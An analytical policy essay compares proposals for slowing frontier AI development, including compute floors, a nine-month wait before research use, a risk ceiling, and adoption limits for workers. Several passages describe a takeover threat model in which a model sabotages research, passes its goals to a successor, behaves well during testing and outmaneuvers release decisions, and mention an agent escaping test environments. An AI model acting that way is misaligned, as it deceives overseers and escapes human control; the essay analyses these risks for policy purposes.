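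Fortune (2026) called the wording "careful and slightly vague". The signatories did not specify which activity should slow, how to measure the pace, what would justify slowing it, or who would decide. Their interpretations differ widely. According to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. Ball's colleague Micah Carroll thinks the world may urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development.

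The letter is just as vague about how people should use the time. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, objects that "emerging risks" could mean models that escape from test environments or future machines that replace humanity. Better security would help contain models during testing, but Soares thinks it would be useless against a superintelligence that improves itself. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is deliberately ambiguous but defends it because he thinks a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signatures. He is probably right, but the ambiguity left others to work out what pacing would involve.

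### The AI Futures Project's options

The AI Futures Project uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AIs above a specified capability level are created. The group wrote its proposals in about a week and calls them tentative. It focuses on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future, and mentions misuse and job losses only in a footnote.

The proposal would impose strict limits no later than when companies reach "Automated Coder", the point at which a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up AI. Members' median forecasts for reaching it range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether strict limits should start immediately, but all favor trying milder ones now.

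The simplest option is a temporary pause during which companies would have to spend all their computing power on inference (running finished models) for outside customers. This would leave none for training, but companies would keep earning money, and their chips would not sit idle as they might under a plain halt. Companies could still weaken the pause by generating training data before it starts, and their engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run. The group regards the pause as a stopgap until the government has rules under which training can resume.

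### Floors for outside use and safety research

A milder version would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power for outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research, leaving only about 5% for making models more capable. By contrast, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published earlier by the same group, projected that a leading company would use only about 20% for outside customers in 2027 as it concentrated on automated research.

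Because of the publication rule, regulators would not have to distinguish safety research from capabilities research. Auditors would mainly check whether a company had published the work. A company that used this computing power to improve its products would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors.

The safety floor would start at about 5% and rise once the auditors had worked out the details. Companies could withhold code that reveals a model's design, and researchers could ask the auditors to approve other exceptions. But a company may keep its best production methods out of experiments that it has to publish, so the results may be less informative about its strongest models.

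Outside use could also let companies get around limits on training, because customers' conversations make useful training data. The group would have companies agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from outsiders.

To estimate the effect of the floors, the group ran its simulation of AI progress, which it had described in *AI Futures Model* (2025). It made three main assumptions:

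- The floors take effect when companies reach Automated Coder.
- The published safety research improves capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power would, so a company in effect has 10% for capabilities.
- Without the floors, AI would progress at the median rate expected by one of two of the group's forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland.

In the simulation, the floors add much more time, but most of it comes while AI is still relatively weak. If the floors made every stage of progress take three times as long, for example, an early stage that would have taken 12 months would gain 24 months, while a late stage that would have taken one month would gain only two. The group would prefer to gain more of the time in the late stages, because those are more dangerous and the AIs of that time could help with alignment research.

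These projections depend heavily on how strongly AI speeds up its own development. When the group revised its model in December 2025, it moved its forecast date for the full automation of coding about three to five years later, largely because it expected less speedup before that point. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model that rules out a runaway software loop and in which the length of task that AI can complete grows in proportion to the growth of computing power. If that is right, holding research to a fixed share of a company's computing power would set the company back once, and its progress would then resume at roughly the old rate as its total computing power grew.

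### Only older models in AI research

Another of the group's options would let companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to conduct or assist with AI research. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days.

Anthropic began using the first version of Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026. If the model finished training at about that time, a nine-month rule would have kept it out of AI research until late November. The public received a filtered model of the same class on 9 June, more than five months before Anthropic's researchers would have been allowed to use Mythos to build a successor.

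Like Amodei's proposed wait, the rule sets a minimum time for each generation of models, so there could be at most four in three years, however fast AI worked. In the simulation, progress is therefore faster than under the floors at low levels of capability and slower at high levels. The rule has the largest effect where self-improvement would otherwise be fastest. Someone who doubts that AI will improve itself quickly can accept the rule, because it would have little effect if they are right.

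The delay would also postpone the point when an AI can sabotage research or pass its own goals to its successor. But auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. The group would like to exempt testing, monitoring and safety work, and would drop the exemptions if companies abused them.

Readers of the AI Futures Project post raised two further problems. The first is that capabilities would build up without real-world feedback on alignment. This matters less if the public uses each model during the nine months, since customers would reveal many of its faults. The second, deciding when training ends, is harder. A company could argue that a model's training ended months ago and that its latest changes were only maintenance.

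### A ceiling on risk

The speed of AI research is only a rough guide to its danger, because a company could move quickly and safely, or slowly with a model that was already sabotaging its work. The AI Futures Project would therefore ideally limit risk directly. Several independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how likely each company was to cause an irreversible catastrophe over a set period. The government would combine their estimates and forbid any company from exceeding a set level of risk.

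In the group's example, assessors expect AI to take 1.5 years at full speed to get from Automated Coder to a system that beats top human experts at virtually every mental task. They put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75%, or about 40% under a risk ceiling that still kept the United States ahead of China. The group calculates that this allows each of three leading companies an average risk of roughly 1% a month.

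The calculation is correct for a period of about 17 months. If n companies each run a risk p of catastrophe every month, the chance that all of them avoid one for m months is (1 − p)^(n × m). With three companies, a 1% risk and 17 months, this is 0.99^51, or about 60%, so the chance of catastrophe is about 40%. By the same method, a 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months implies a risk of about 2.5% a month for each company, so the 1% ceiling would cut the monthly risk by more than half.

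| Months at 1% per company | One company | Three companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11% | 30% | 45% |
| 17 | 16% | 40% | 57% |
| 30 | 26% | 60% | 78% |

However, 17 months is slightly shorter than the transition would take without a slowdown, and a ceiling that slows companies also prolongs exposure to the monthly risk. If the transition took 30 months, including the extra year or so that the group thinks the American lead allows, the total risk would reach about 60%. Each company would have to stay below 0.6% a month to keep the total at 40%. The limit must also fall as more companies reach the frontier, since five companies at 1% a month each would bring the total to 57% in 17 months.

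The table treats the companies' risks as independent, which probably overstates the total. Companies use similar methods, so the difficulty of alignment would affect all of them together. The group would also let the limit rise above 1% in dangerous months, because it assumes the early months are safer.

Even 1% is an enormous risk to allow. The US Federal Aviation Administration permits at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. A 1% risk spread evenly over a month is about 14,000 times as high per hour, and the outcome the group is considering, the possible end of humanity, is far worse than a plane crash.

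A risk ceiling has an advantage over a speed limit because it rewards caution. A company that catches a model trying to pass its goals to its successor has reason to withdraw the model, since that lowers the company's assessed risk. Companies would also have reason to use less efficient methods that are easier to monitor. Mowshowitz finds the risk ceiling the most interesting option and likes a minimum share for safety research alongside it.

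Nobody can reliably distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.5% risk, and METR's published risk assessment of AI companies contains no numerical estimates. Companies would press assessors for lower figures, and the AI Futures Project concedes that a hostile government could use subjective judgments to punish a company it disliked. A rule about shares of computing power is much harder to abuse because it treats every company alike and auditors can check compliance from records. Yearly shares may be cruder, but they are safer for a first law.

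### The Institute for Progress version

IFP first tests the letter's claims and finds some support for the claim that companies are automating AI research quickly. METR, for example, estimates with a simple model that AI will be able to do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. But IFP finds mixed evidence that automation has already sped up AI progress. Anthropic's own tests put its Mythos models on a faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

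IFP therefore makes its definition of pacing conditional. The government would first work out which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would encourage it to shift computing power and staff away from that research. Those resources could go to wider use of AI, such as serving customers or building applications like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, or to research on making models safer or helping society withstand AI's effects.

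IFP's plan is narrower than the AI Futures Project's floors, which would apply to a company's entire computing budget. IFP stresses that "paced" AI research might still advance much faster than it does today. It doesn't think current evidence justifies moving any resources, but it recommends that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation work with the companies and other experts to write guidelines in advance. IFP proposes no thresholds and no share of computing power for a company to move, so its plan leaves open much of what it finds vague in the word "pacing".

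IFP's most useful addition is the link between resilience and the need to slow down. It argues that if computer systems were highly secure and defenders could patch them quickly, the government would not have needed to restrict Mythos. Stronger defenses would let AI research go further before it crossed a threshold. IFP proposes "Operation Patchlight", a three-year program that would give defenders of critical infrastructure free computing power and AI security tools. It also wants companies that make DNA to screen customers and orders, and calls for $80 million a year to detect new pathogens early.

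These investments would be worthwhile even if nobody ever fully automated AI research, so they are easier to justify now than a floor of 70%.

### Why outsiders should have a model first

The AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a delay in release can do harm unless companies also slow development and internal use. The essay describes how an AI takeover might happen:

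1. A company uses a model internally to do AI research, and the model helps to build a more capable successor.
2. The company releases the successor, which takes over if it has both the ability and the desire. Otherwise the company uses it to build another model.

The catastrophe in this account happens after release, but the limit has to apply earlier, when the company first lets a model do AI research. A successor's goals depend on the model that built it, so by the time of a safety test before release, a misaligned builder may have passed on its own goals. A successor strong enough to take over might behave well during testing or outmaneuver the people deciding on its release, and rivals' progress would add pressure to release it anyway.

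The gap between internal and public models can be dangerous even if the AI obeys its makers. IFP fears that a widening gap could concentrate economic power in one company or give it a large advantage in hacking or persuasion. IFP calls these risks speculative but notes that companies have often used imbalances of power to cause widespread harm.

How far the public falls behind the newest models depends on both the length of the release delay and the speed of progress. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects full automation to produce daily jumps in capability as large as those that now take three to six months. A 90-day delay would leave the public at most one such jump behind today, but 90 jumps behind at Hammond's speed. His forecast extends recent trends very far, but any acceleration would widen the gap under a rule that fixes the delay in days.

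AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* warns that companies may never release some of their most important AI systems. Those systems would be hidden from the public and policymakers but could still be stolen or sabotaged. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) recommends that companies extend their safety policies to internal use and, before staff use a model, test it for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims.

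Existing laws only partly cover AI models used inside companies. In its essay, the AI Futures Project criticizes California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act for delaying release without restraining internal use. According to IFP, both laws do require companies to publish safety frameworks that cover internal models. Neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack on Hugging Face.

For models that can almost automate AI research, the essay recommends that companies release each one before using it to build the next. The nine-month rule would have the same effect. IFP does not ask for this sequence, but moving computing power from internal research to customers would also narrow the gap. Either way, outside researchers could study the models, other institutions would have similar abilities, and society could adapt to each small step.

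The essay tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it. That seems too soon, because Anthropic's partners repaired hundreds of serious flaws while the model was restricted, and no filters were ready at the start. A better rule would bar a developer from using a model in AI research for at least as long as the developer withholds it from the public. Defenders would still get a head start, and the developer could not use those months to pull further ahead.

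Releasing a model can also raise the risk of misalignment, because rivals can use it in their own AI research or copy its abilities. This speeds up the race and leaves the leader less room for caution. The essay describes this as possibly the largest drawback of early release. Filters that block frontier AI research might reduce the problem, and Anthropic has begun to try them.

### What wider use would cost

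If a company raised the share of its computing power that serves customers from 20% to 70%, those customers could run about 3.5 times as much AI. Prices would probably fall as companies looked for buyers. More employers could then automate work sooner, though how many did would depend on limits that have little to do with computing power.

Extra computing power would let criminals run more attacks at a lower price, though it would not give them abilities that the models lack. A 70% floor would also give companies a reason to accept questionable customers and to loosen filters that interrupt honest ones. It would put pressure on a company that wanted to postpone a release, because its older models might not attract enough business.

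The floor itself therefore needs a safeguard against misuse. A regulator could count only AI use that passes through tested filters toward the floor. It could also subsidize defense by giving extra credit for computing power that a company donates to hospitals, utilities and open-source maintainers. This would work less well for biology, where defenders cannot use much more AI than they already have. However, the AI Futures Project notes that refusing dangerous requests hurts defenders less in biology than in hacking.

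The essay argues that delaying release probably reduces misuse over weeks or months, has an unclear effect over one to five years, and is likely to be harmful later. It reasons that defenders learn from gradual release and would be unprepared for a sudden jump after a long delay. This is plausible for software, though Glasswing's backlog of unpatched flaws suggests that wider access alone is not enough.

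Neither group pairs wider AI use with help for workers. None of IFP's 23 recommendations concerns lost jobs, and the AI Futures Project mentions the subject only in its footnote. This is a serious gap in a plan meant to speed up AI's spread through the economy. The common claim about jobs is right for these proposals, because they would protect workers from the effects of future models while exposing them faster to current ones. Wage insurance, retraining or conditions on how employers use AI would have to come from separate laws.

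### Who could impose the limits

The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require pacing now, with almost no preparation. A reader who seems to know the law objects that no statute mentions computing budgets or training runs, and that the Supreme Court recently took a narrow view of the president's economic emergency powers. The reader expects a new law and the rules under it to take four to six years, so they could arrive years after companies reach Automated Coder. Another reader replies that Congress has passed emergency laws within days.

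The recall of Fable 5 showed that the government can use export controls to stop a release almost overnight, but not that officials can tell a company how to divide its computing power. A court might well rule that they can't.

Hammond suggests a faster route through section 708 of the Defense Production Act. Companies would form a consortium with narrow protection from antitrust law, pay for outside testing, and carry out coordinated delays. In a September 2026 statement on the New York State Assembly website, the legislators behind three state AI safety laws asked the laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework immediately.

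A voluntary agreement is weakest when it would restrict a company most. METR's access to Anthropic, the best example of an auditor inside a company, depends on Anthropic's consent. One reader points out that a company could cooperate while the findings were harmless and withdraw access when an audit would delay its training. Bank examiners don't have this problem because the law gives them a right to enter.

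### How long China would need to catch up

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months in raw capability. Chinese companies make much of their progress by copying American models and methods, so the group thinks they would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. ChinaTalk similarly estimates 13 to 14 months without American help. Both catch-up estimates are informed guesses. IFP's estimate of about eight months for Chinese and open-weight models is their lag while they can still copy.

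The year applies to a halt, and it would be shorter under the group's other options. Under the floors, AI companies would sell outsiders more of the output that Chinese companies can learn from. Under the nine-month rule, each new model would go on sale before its makers could use it for research. An American slowdown that kept Chinese companies supplied with better models would therefore use up more of the lead for each month of delay. Companies could reduce this loss by blocking large-scale copying, and IFP also wants the government to help with this.

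Some critics think any American slowdown is a mistake. One reader argues that if AI is as dangerous as the AI Futures Project fears, it is even more important that Western countries develop it first. This argument depends on Western developers being able to control what they build, which the events of July gave reason to doubt, and to keep it from being stolen. American companies' security cannot yet withstand a determined foreign government, so if one of them raced to superhuman AI, China might steal it soon afterwards. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could have a larger lead when it matters if it slowed capabilities while hurrying to improve security.

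The plan depends on using the time for security and on choosing the right moment. The United States can use its lead only once. If it paused for a year now, it would use that year on relatively weak models and might have no lead left when stronger ones arrived. If it waited for Automated Coder, it might miss the moment because people disagreed about whether companies had reached it. The group proposes gaining practice with mild limits early, starting with a safety floor of 5% to 20%, and speeding up again if China seems about to take the lead.

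IFP would first try to lengthen the American lead over China. Seven of its recommendations aim at this, mostly through tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment, protection of model weights, and more electricity for American data centers. These measures could make China less willing to agree to a joint slowdown, although IFP hopes the added leverage would help in negotiations.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States could gain at most about a year by acting alone, but years or even decades through an agreement with China. Under an agreement, each side would need to check that the other was not secretly training stronger models. IFP thinks that the threat of legal action could enforce domestic limits without new technology, but that an international agreement today would require large-scale inspections or the closing of data centers. Better tools could detect, for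 instance from a data center's power use, whether it was training a model or serving customers. By one optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world are working on such tools.

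## Limits on how fast employers adopt AI

IFP and the AI Futures Project would put more AI into workplaces without helping the people it displaces. An adoption limit does nearly the reverse, because it slows employers and leaves the AI companies' research alone. The economics of automation mostly supports the common claim that limits on deployment suit job loss better than limits on development. Economists have found good reasons to slow the use of a labor-saving technology for some years, and much weaker reasons to slow its development. But their models assume that displaced workers have other jobs to move to. If AI could do almost any office job, that assumption would fail, and the pace of capability development would matter much more.

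### Why speed matters

A worker who loses a job to a machine has to find another job, retrain or retire, and all of these take time. Retirement and ordinary job changes absorb much of the loss when an occupation shrinks slowly, so employers may not need to dismiss many people. A rapid decline leaves thousands of people with the same skills competing for a few openings.

In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) estimate how fast American workers left jobs affected by earlier shocks. Workers left routine jobs that machines could do at about 2.7% a year, and left industries facing new competition from China at 1.8% a year. At 2.7%, half of the original workers would still be in their routine jobs after about 26 years if nobody retired.

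The losses in such periods are large. Lehr and Restrepo cite a study by David Autor and colleagues, who found that between 1992 and 2007 the average worker in an industry exposed to Chinese imports lost half a year's pay relative to workers in other industries. They also cite Cortes, who found that the wages of people who held routine jobs in 1985 had fallen 16% by 2007 relative to those of similar workers elsewhere.

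Sudden job loss is worse for workers who cannot borrow. A displaced worker's income usually falls at once and partly recovers later, so borrowing in the meantime would make sense. But banks rarely lend against a job the borrower has not found yet, and many people have no savings.

*The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI and concludes that slow adjustment "severely limits" how well the labor market can absorb rapid advances. If AI spreads quickly, the obstacles to changing jobs matter in the long run as well as the short run, and a minority of workers bear most of the losses.

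### How companies can automate too fast

Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, explain why companies that pursue profit in the ordinary way can automate too quickly. Their argument has four steps:

1. A company invests in automation if the future savings, discounted at the market interest rate, exceed the cost.
2. Automation lowers wages in the affected occupation early on.
3. Displaced workers expect to earn more once they have moved to other work. They would like to borrow against that income but can't, so a dollar today is worth more to them than the interest rate implies.
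4. The company takes no account of this, so it automates more than is efficient.

A government would therefore want to slow automation even if it cared only about efficiency, not equality. But it would eventually want to stop intervening, because workers who have settled into new jobs no longer need to borrow.

Beraja and Zorzi simulate the US economy from 1980, when routine jobs employed about 56% of workers. In the simulation, nobody can borrow, and anyone who changes occupation becomes 18% less productive. Without intervention, automation takes 16 years to reach half its final level. The best policy extends this to 22 years by taxing investment in automation. The tax starts at about 5%, rises to around 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25.

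In Beraja and Zorzi's simulation, slowing automation gives workers in the automated occupations a gain equivalent to 0.80% more consumption. Other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%, which leaves a modest overall gain of 0.20%. However, the simulation reproduces the fairly slow automation of the past four decades. Beraja and Zorzi found larger gains when the wage gap between automated and other jobs opened faster than it really did, which is what many people fear from AI.

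Lehr and Restrepo reach a similar policy from a different starting point. Their government wants to ease the transition for people who lose out, and they derive a formula for the best tax on the new technology at each moment. For every group of workers, the government multiplies three numbers, and the tax rate is the sum of the results:

- the group's total wages, divided by total spending on the technology
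- how much more an extra dollar is worth to that group than to the average person
- how strongly wider use of the technology lowers the group's wages

The tax is high at first, when many people are still in the declining occupation and short of money. As they leave, the tax helps fewer people, and it falls to zero. For the automation of routine jobs, the formula gives a tax of 7.5% to 10% from 1985 to 1995, followed by a gradual reduction. Workers in those jobs lost 1% to 3% in welfare, and Lehr and Restrepo calculate that the tax would have prevented the entire loss.

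The two results are less independent than they look, because both teams fitted their models to Cortes's data on routine jobs. Under both policies, a tax that holds up wages in a declining occupation also gives people less reason to leave it. Lehr and Restrepo advise governments to withdraw the tax sooner if workers respond strongly to this incentive to stay.

### Taxing a technology's use or slowing its progress

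Lehr and Restrepo also ask whether society would gain if the technology itself improved more slowly, which matters for choosing between limits on adoption and limits on training.

If a machine does for $70 a task that a worker does for $100, a 5% tax on using the machine raises its cost to $73.50. The company still buys the machine, and the government receives $3.50, which it can pay out to displaced workers. The tax stops only companies for which the machine was barely cheaper than a worker, so society loses little. If slower research instead left the machine costing $73.50, each task would use up an extra $3.50 in real resources, and the government would have no revenue to pay out.

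In Lehr and Restrepo's model, faster technical progress always raises welfare if the government has set the best tax. Without a tax, slower progress could help or hurt. They estimate that slower progress would have brought no gain in either of their US cases, the automation of routine jobs and the rise of Chinese imports, if everyone's welfare counted equally.

This result is the strongest support for the common claim that governments should slow adoption and let research continue if their aim is to protect workers. The model leaves out misuse and misalignment, so the result is not evidence against slowing research to reduce those risks.

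The conclusion also assumes that displaced workers can move to occupations that the new technology does not disrupt. In the model, their wages there rise as the economy grows, and everyone is better off in the long run. This assumption may not hold for AI, because a call-center worker who retrains as a bookkeeper may find that AI can do bookkeeping by then. If AI takes over new occupations as fast as people can move into them, there is no clear point at which to end a temporary tax on adoption, and slowing AI's improvement becomes more attractive.

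### A possible tipping point

Some people fear that job losses from AI could lead to further job losses. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) describes a loop in which companies replace staff with AI, displaced workers spend less, other companies miss their sales targets, and those companies replace more staff to cut costs. New kinds of work counteract the loop, but Chen, who works in electrical and computer engineering at New York University, derives a threshold beyond which they no longer keep up and workers' share of national income collapses.

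In the model, the threshold is a rate of growth in AI capability, which is separate from the speed of adoption. If such a threshold existed and the economy were close to it, slowing capability development would protect jobs directly, contrary to the common claim.

Chen's preprint gives little reason to think so. With its own parameter values, its formula gives a threshold of about 44% growth a year, and new kinds of work raise that further. Yet Chen presents growth of 40% a year as an example of runaway displacement and growth of 20% as enough to cause a crisis. In 2,000 simulations with randomly drawn parameters, the median outcome was benign, but demand fell short by more than 30% in about 14% of them. That 14% depends on the parameter ranges Chen used, so it is not the probability of a real crisis, and Chen describes the work as a stress test rather than a forecast.

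### How fast employers are adopting AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau surveys businesses about their use of AI. Until November 2025 it asked whether they used AI to produce goods or services. It then broadened the question to cover any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026), so figures from before and after the change are not comparable.

Under the new question, the share of US firms using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. It reached 24.6% in late September and early October, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, the consultancy Kent Applied's chart of the same survey. If the pace since November continued, half of US firms would be using AI in about three more years.

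Large companies are much more likely to use AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated that an average of 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI over the six surveys to October. Because these firms employ so many people, the share of workers at firms that use AI is higher than the share of firms that use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that the 18% of firms using AI at the turn of the year accounted for 32% of employment.

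Between November and January, these firms expected adoption to reach 22% within six months, and it did at about that time. Adoption has so far been planned and fairly steady, without the sudden jumps in hacking ability that new models have shown.

A firm that answers yes to the Census question may use AI very little. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine percent of their firms used AI, a far higher share than in the Census survey, which covers many more small businesses. But the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years.

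Over the next three years, executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%. Employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. The cut that executives forecast is small compared with ordinary staff turnover, although an average can hide large cuts in a few occupations.

### What has happened to jobs so far

The best-known evidence of harm concerns young workers. Stanford researchers Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records to compare occupations with more and less exposure to AI. In November 2025, they found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen 16% relative to others, while employment of older workers and in unexposed occupations had held steady (Tawil 2026, *The AI Labor Debate*, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace). By their August 2026 update, the gap was 19%.

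The 19% is a relative gap, not the share of young workers whom employers dismissed. Companies could produce the same gap by hiring fewer beginners while other employment grew. The update's title, which begins *No Widespread Displacement*, is consistent with this.

Remote work could also explain part of the gap. The jobs most exposed to AI are mostly done on a computer, so they are also the easiest to do from home. Beginners learn a great deal by sitting near experienced colleagues, so a company whose staff work from home may prefer to hire people who already know the job, with or without AI. In the original study, the Stanford researchers found that jobs suited to remote work did not account for the whole gap. Remote work also spread in 2020, more than two years before the gap opened, so any effect would have come after a long delay.

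Wu found no spike in unemployment among graduates. Both findings can be true, because a graduate who can't get a junior programming job may take a job in a shop or go back to university, and neither counts as unemployment. Graduates also include teachers, nurses and engineers, whose work AI has affected less. But the absence of a spike makes a general collapse in hiring unlikely so far.

The evidence on wages is also weak. Chen compared 22 groups of occupations and found that wages grew more slowly between 2019 and 2023 in those with more exposure to AI. But wages in the more exposed groups were already growing more slowly between 2015 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. After Chen subtracted this earlier pattern, the remaining effect could easily have been due to chance. Exposure had no clear relationship with employment growth.

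Overall, the evidence suggests that AI has made it harder for some young people to start a career, but that most workers have not yet felt an effect. A training limit imposed in 2026 would do little for these young people, because the models that may have eliminated entry-level jobs are already on sale.

### Would a training limit protect jobs later?

The effect a training limit could have on future jobs depends on how long employers take to adopt a new capability. Tawil describes a "patient" camp of economists and computer scientists who expect adoption to take decades, including those who see AI as a normal technology. They point out that factories needed more than 40 years to reorganize around electricity. A company has to connect AI to old computer systems, settle who is liable for its mistakes, and check its work. If a model is right 99% of the time and nobody knows which answers are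 wrong, staff may still have to check all of them.

If the patient camp is right, a one-year pause in training would make almost no difference to jobs for years, because employers would still be learning to use the models they already had. It would delay only the effects of models that did not yet exist.

The opposing camp, whom Tawil calls "the alarmed", expects AI systems that could act as "drop-in remote workers". Such a system would use the same email, documents and software as an employee who works from home, so a company could use it without redesigning anything. Employers would mostly avoid the long delay that came with adopting electricity. They could replace people within months of a new model's release, so the release date would largely determine when people lost their jobs.

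Both camps could cite test results from March 2026. On 220 professional tasks from OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, expert judges rated GPT-5.4's work as good as or better than a human professional's 83% of the time. On the Remote Labor Index, which consists of freelance projects that take people several days, the best system completed only 4.17% to a professional standard. The scores probably differ because GDPval tasks take a person about seven hours and come with clear instructions, while freelance projects require more planning and can go wrong in more ways. Newer models are considerably more capable, so the Remote Labor Index score may already be out of date. That index is the more important of the two to watch, because a drop-in AI worker would have to do well on it.

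Even if the people alarmed about job losses are right, the form of the limit matters. Suppose AI will replace a million workers in one occupation, at 250,000 a year, and other employers can hire 150,000 of them a year.

| Policy | Workers displaced | Largest number waiting for new work |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 250,000 a year for four years | 400,000 |
| One-year delay in training | The same, starting a year later | 400,000 |
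| Adoption limit that halves the pace | 125,000 a year for eight years | Almost none |

Delaying training postpones the job losses but doesn't make them more gradual, so it helps only if people use the extra year to prepare. If 150,000 workers found other jobs before the new system arrived, the largest number waiting at any one time would fall to 340,000. An announced delay would therefore do more good than an unannounced one, because workers could save money and look for other work.

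A rule that slowed every later generation of models, such as the nine-month wait before companies may use a model in AI research, would postpone job losses and also spread them out, which a single delay would not. If drop-in AI workers arrive, such a rule might also be easier to enforce than a limit on adoption. Only a few companies train frontier models, but millions of employers could subscribe to an AI worker or buy the same service from a contractor abroad.

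So far, the evidence favors those who expect employers to adopt AI slowly. About three-quarters of US firms reported no use of AI as late as October 2026, years after capable models went on sale. But this evidence comes from tools that employees have to learn to use, so it is a much weaker guide to how fast employers would adopt a system that could take over a whole job.

### The dockworkers' contract

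Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts limit automation through their contract. After a three-day strike in October 2024, members of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) ratified a six-year agreement with port employers in February 2025. The agreement runs through September 2030 and raises wages by about 62%. Like the previous contract, it bars fully automated terminals. Employers may still introduce semi-automated equipment under terms that protect ILA jobs.

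The dispute also involved software. In June 2024 the union broke off talks because a terminal in Mobile, Alabama, was using an automated gate that processed trucks without ILA labor.

The contract makes employers slower to replace people with machines that run on their own. It does not stop them from making each dockworker more productive, and it has no effect on warehouses, trucking companies or West Coast ports, where some terminals are already automated. It also does not slow the development of better port machinery, which manufacturers can still sell abroad.

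The contract resembles the temporary tax that economists recommend in one useful respect. It identifies the affected workers precisely, which governments find difficult, and protects them for a limited time. In other respects it is cruder:

- The tax falls gradually, but the contract's ban is complete until 2030 and then open to renegotiation all at once. If employers won that negotiation, workers could face several years of postponed automation together.
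- The tax raises money that a government could share out, whereas shippers and their customers bear the cost of the contract and the benefits go to ILA members.
- Higher wages attract people to stay in an occupation that may shrink, and increase what an employer would save by replacing them.

Few of the workers most exposed to AI could negotiate anything similar. Dockworkers have a strong union and can close ports that the whole economy depends on. Only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union. A union also has a duty to its present members, so its contract may do little for the young people who would have joined later. Young people are the group with the clearest sign of harm from AI so far.

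### California's law on firing decisions

In September 2026 California adopted a law that prohibits employers from letting AI alone decide to fire a worker. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act, an earlier bill on automated decisions about workers.

A law that requires a person to make dismissal decisions slows one use of AI, the automation of dismissals. Some employers use software to track attendance, speed or sales, and they could easily let it dismiss whoever scores lowest. A person making the decision may notice errors, such as medical leave counted as absence. But a manager who approves hundreds of recommendations without reading them formally complies with the law while giving workers little protection.

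The law does not restrict most of the job losses that people fear from AI. If a company buys an AI agent to answer customers and then dismisses 500 call-center staff, its managers made that decision, not the AI. A rule about firing also cannot help people who would have applied for jobs that the company no longer advertises. Chen points out that a hiring freeze is the most likely early sign of displacement and the hardest to detect, because it produces no layoffs to count.

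The law therefore protects workers against unfair treatment by machines but does little to slow adoption. Reducing unfair dismissals is worthwhile whatever happens to the number of jobs. But slowing displacement would require a different measure, such as a tax on automation, a required notice period before AI replaces a team, or a limit on how many jobs a company may automate in a year.

Several governments have tried or considered taxes of this kind. Beraja and Zorzi mention that South Korea reduced its tax credits for investment in automation, that Nevada taxed autonomous vehicles, and that lawmakers in Geneva proposed taxing automated cashiers. The United States could begin by removing its tax bias toward automation. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, argue that the country taxes labor too heavily compared with capital and so encourages more automation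 than is good for society. They estimate that the best mix of taxes would raise employment by about 4%.

### How adoption limits affect the other risks

If employers adopted AI more slowly, misaligned models could also do less damage to their users, since fewer agents would have access to company records, bank accounts and control systems. Slower adoption would not prevent an agent from escaping from its developer's own tests, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

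A strict and widespread adoption limit might slow capability development a little, because lower sales would leave AI companies with less money for training. It could also concentrate power if AI companies used their newest models freely while hospitals, shops and local governments had to wait. An exemption for uses that assist staff without replacing them would reduce this problem, though officials would have to judge which uses qualify.

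### Paying workers instead of slowing employers

Compensating displaced workers would be better than slowing adoption if governments could aim the payments accurately. Lehr and Restrepo show that a government able to pay exactly the workers a technology displaced would have no reason to tax the technology. Society would get the full benefit of automation without anyone bearing the loss.

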